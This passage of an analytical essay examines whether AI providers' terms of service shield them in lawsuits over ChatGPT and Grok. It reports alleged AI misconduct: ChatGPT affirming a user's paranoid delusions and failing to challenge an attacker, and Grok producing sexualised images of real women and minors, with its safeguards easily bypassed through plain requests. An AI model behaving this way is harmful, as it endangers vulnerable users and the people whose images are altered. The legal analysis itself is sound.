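The other claimant who objected to combining the cases was a bank representing the estate of Suzanne Adams, an 83-year-old woman in Connecticut. Police said her son killed her and then himself in August 2025. The estate alleges that ChatGPT confirmed his paranoid delusions about her, according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI can point to the son's actions and illness, but Adams was not a party to any promise he made when he opened his account.

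Families of people killed or injured at Tumbler Ridge, who filed seven suits in a San Francisco federal court in April 2026, are in the same position. According to Michigan Public (2026), they allege that OpenAI failed to report the attacker's conversations to the authorities, and that ChatGPT was defective because it didn't challenge her or direct her to real-world help. Neither allegation requires her to have bypassed a safeguard.

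In a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI used different arguments from those it made against the Raines. It asked a federal court to dismiss the claim, arguing that it couldn't have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, as Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports. A company with no terms could make the same arguments. They also carry a risk for the provider, because better detection makes it harder to say that the company couldn't have known.

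### Grok and the images on X

The Grok scandal began with a feature that let X users tag Grok in a post and ask it to edit other people's photographs. Grok posted the results as public replies. According to KQED's *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit* (2026), X first offered the feature to paying subscribers, then opened image generation to everyone in December 2025. Lawyers for people who later sued say Grok then produced hundreds of thousands of increasingly explicit images of women and minors.

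One of those people says she posted a fully clothed photograph of herself on 2 January 2026 and found a sexualised version on X the next day. Another says Grok publicly posted at least six altered images of her within two days. These are allegations, but X and its AI company, xAI (now SpaceXSI), changed the product in response to the wider problem.

X put much of the responsibility on users, announcing that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. Elon Musk, who controls both X and the company that makes Grok, said that Grok made images only "according to user requests", and that "adversarial hacking" of prompts could have unexpected results. Branch, an advocate at the campaign group Public Citizen, cites these statements in the essay *The Case for Suspending Grok's Federal Deployment* and replies that a system isn't under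 control if users can predictably bypass its safeguards.

Musk's two explanations describe different situations. If a user has to trick Grok, that can fairly be called circumvention. But the people suing say that users obtained the images with short, plain requests. A user who openly asks for a forbidden image and receives it may have broken the platform's content rules, and perhaps the criminal law, but hasn't circumvented much of a safeguard. xAI had also weakened the distinction itself. In July 2025 it released a "spicy" mode that removed protections against adult content, according to *X focuses its automated enforcement on child protection in the UK* (Duong, 2026). Branch adds that earlier that year Musk had invited users to post their most "unhinged" explicit results from Grok.

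On 8 January xAI restricted image generation on X again. Later that month it said Grok's account on X would no longer edit photographs of real people to show them in revealing clothing. Branch reports that independent tests still produced sexualised images, particularly on Grok's separate website and app, and Grok produced nude images in response to Mindgard's prompt as late as July. But the January changes show that the company could restrict the feature within days, which makes it harder to blame the images on users alone.

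Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, opened an investigation into X on 12 January under the Online Safety Act. The Act requires services to assess and reduce the risk of illegal content and to remove such content quickly. These duties belong to the service, so X can't meet them by showing that its users broke its terms. Ofcom can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue. The European Commission also began investigating, and California's attorney general ordered xAI to stop creating and distributing sexualised images of minors. Neither the investigations nor the order is a finding that either company broke the law.

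Minnesota went further by banning tools that add realistic nudity to a person's picture. Since 1 August 2026, its law has imposed a penalty of $500,000 for each violation. xAI sued to block the law, arguing that it restricts free speech. According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* (2026), on 4 September a judge refused to suspend the law, mainly because xAI had waited three months to sue and hadn't shown that it would suffer irreparable harm. xAI appealed. Under a ban like this, a clause that forbids users from requesting such pictures gives the provider little protection if its tool still makes them.

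### St. Clair and the clause about where to sue

Ashley St. Clair, a writer and the mother of one of Musk's children, sued xAI in New York on 15 January 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Ashley St. Clair Sues Elon Musk’s xAI Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026) reports her allegations that Grok altered real photographs of her, some from her childhood, to show her naked, and that xAI failed to take the images down when she asked.

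xAI sued her in Texas. It didn't accuse her of manipulating Grok. It argued that she had broken its terms by suing in New York, since they require users to bring disputes in Texas. St. Clair replied that the terms don't apply, because she was suing over images that Grok had made of her without her consent, not over her own use of the platform, Fortune (2026) reported. In April she asked the Texas court to throw out the company's suit as "jurisdictional bullying", a phrase that Curley (2026), in *XAI's Suit Is 'Jurisdictional Bullying,' Musk Child's Mom Says*, quotes.

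Her objection to the terms is strong. The person who asks Grok for a sexual image chooses the victim, and the harm is the same whether or not she has an X account. Many victims do have one, and X's terms cover much of what they do there. If those terms also cover their claims over the images, they have fewer choices in pursuing them than victims who never joined X.

xAI has had some success all the same. A New York judge ordered her case to Texas and in July refused to delay the move while she asked an appeals court to intervene, as Mealey's' *Federal Judge Won’t Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok’s Sexual Images* (2026) reports. In August xAI asked the Texas court to keep its own suit alive, according to Law360's *X.AI Says Suit Against Mother Of Musk's Child Should Go On*. These rulings concern where the case belongs, and don't decide whether xAI is responsible for the images.

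The company did worse in San José, where four people have brought a proposed class action. It argued that three were X users who had each clicked "Got it" twice on a notice of updated terms. The plaintiffs' lawyers answered that the company hadn't shown which sign-up screen each of them saw. The fourth, who is not alleged to be an X user, says her father used Grok to make sexual images of her as a minor.

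On 28 September a federal judge refused to pause the case or move it to Texas, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*. A month earlier, another California judge found in a privacy case that Grok's sign-up page gave too little notice of the terms to bind the user, PPC Land reported.

### What the attorneys general allege

State attorneys general can sue companies for misleading consumers in their states. Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight others, from Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia, filed separate but coordinated suits on 14 October. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, explain that the main charge in the October suits is that OpenAI lacked good grounds for telling people, especially parents, that its products were safe.

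The states allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage violence and suicide. They point out that some guardrails are easy to circumvent, and accuse OpenAI of repeatedly releasing models with too little safety testing. They also say OpenAI created a false appearance of safety, partly through its age ratings and an unfulfilled pledge to devote more of its computing power to safety research. Separately, they allege that OpenAI collected children's data without proper consent.

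OpenAI responded that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on industry-wide policies. If the protections are as good as OpenAI says, their quality is relevant to the charge of deception. But an industry-leading safeguard can still be easy to defeat if other companies' safeguards are worse.

The terms are of little use to OpenAI here. The states aren't its customers, and their main claim concerns what the company told the public before anyone typed a prompt. A parent who hears that a chatbot is safe for a 13-year-old won't assume that this holds only if the child never rephrases a question. OpenAI could point to its published ban on circumvention as evidence that it never promised perfect safeguards, but the states could use the same clause to show that it knew people got past them.

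### When the terms have helped

| Case | Did the person suing accept the terms? | What the provider relies on | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raine | OpenAI relies on Adam's acceptance, but his parents also sue for their own loss | Circumvention and other misuse | Defence undecided |
| Florida State University | The claim concerns the gunman's use, not hers | OpenAI couldn't have known and had no duty to warn | OpenAI has asked for dismissal |
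| St. Clair | xAI says that she did | The clause on where to sue | New York judge sent her case to Texas |
| Grok class action | Disputed for three people; the fourth isn't alleged to use X | The clause on where to sue | Judge refused to move or pause it |
| State attorneys general | No | OpenAI's protections for young users | Undecided |

So far the terms have helped providers mainly with procedure. They helped xAI move one case to a court it preferred, although the same kind of clause failed in San José. No court in the five cases has decided that a user's breach frees the provider from responsibility for the harm.

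None of these courts has decided how much it matters that a safeguard was easy to defeat, but we have good reason to expect it to matter. If an ordinary user can get past a safeguard in ten minutes, the provider should expect many to do so and can't easily call the result unforeseeable. If it takes an expert 30 hours, most of the blame may fairly belong to the expert. Testers already measure the time and skill needed to defeat safeguards, so courts needn't rely on how a company's marketing describes them.

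But those measurements have to match the harm. The AI Security Institute's expert hours show how well a model resists someone seeking help with a biological weapon. They are poor evidence of how it treats a distressed teenager who returns every night for months, uses no special technique and gradually changes the tone of the conversation. A provider could have excellent results on biological weapons and still have no test results for long-term conversations like these.

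The strength of the defence also affects what providers spend on safety. If any breach excused the provider, it could save money by writing a broad clause instead of building a better classifier. But if courts ignored breaches entirely, the provider would pay for harm that users went to great lengths to cause, and would probably refuse many more honest requests as a result. Dividing the blame by percentages avoids both results, as long as the jury sees evidence about the safeguard as well as the user.

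A provider that wants to rely on its terms should keep records of how it tested the safeguard against the kind of use that caused the harm, what it knew about earlier failures, and what it did each time its software flagged the account. A claimant's lawyer will ask for the same records. If they show that the provider knew ordinary users were getting past the safeguard and left it unchanged, proof that the user accepted the terms won't help it much.
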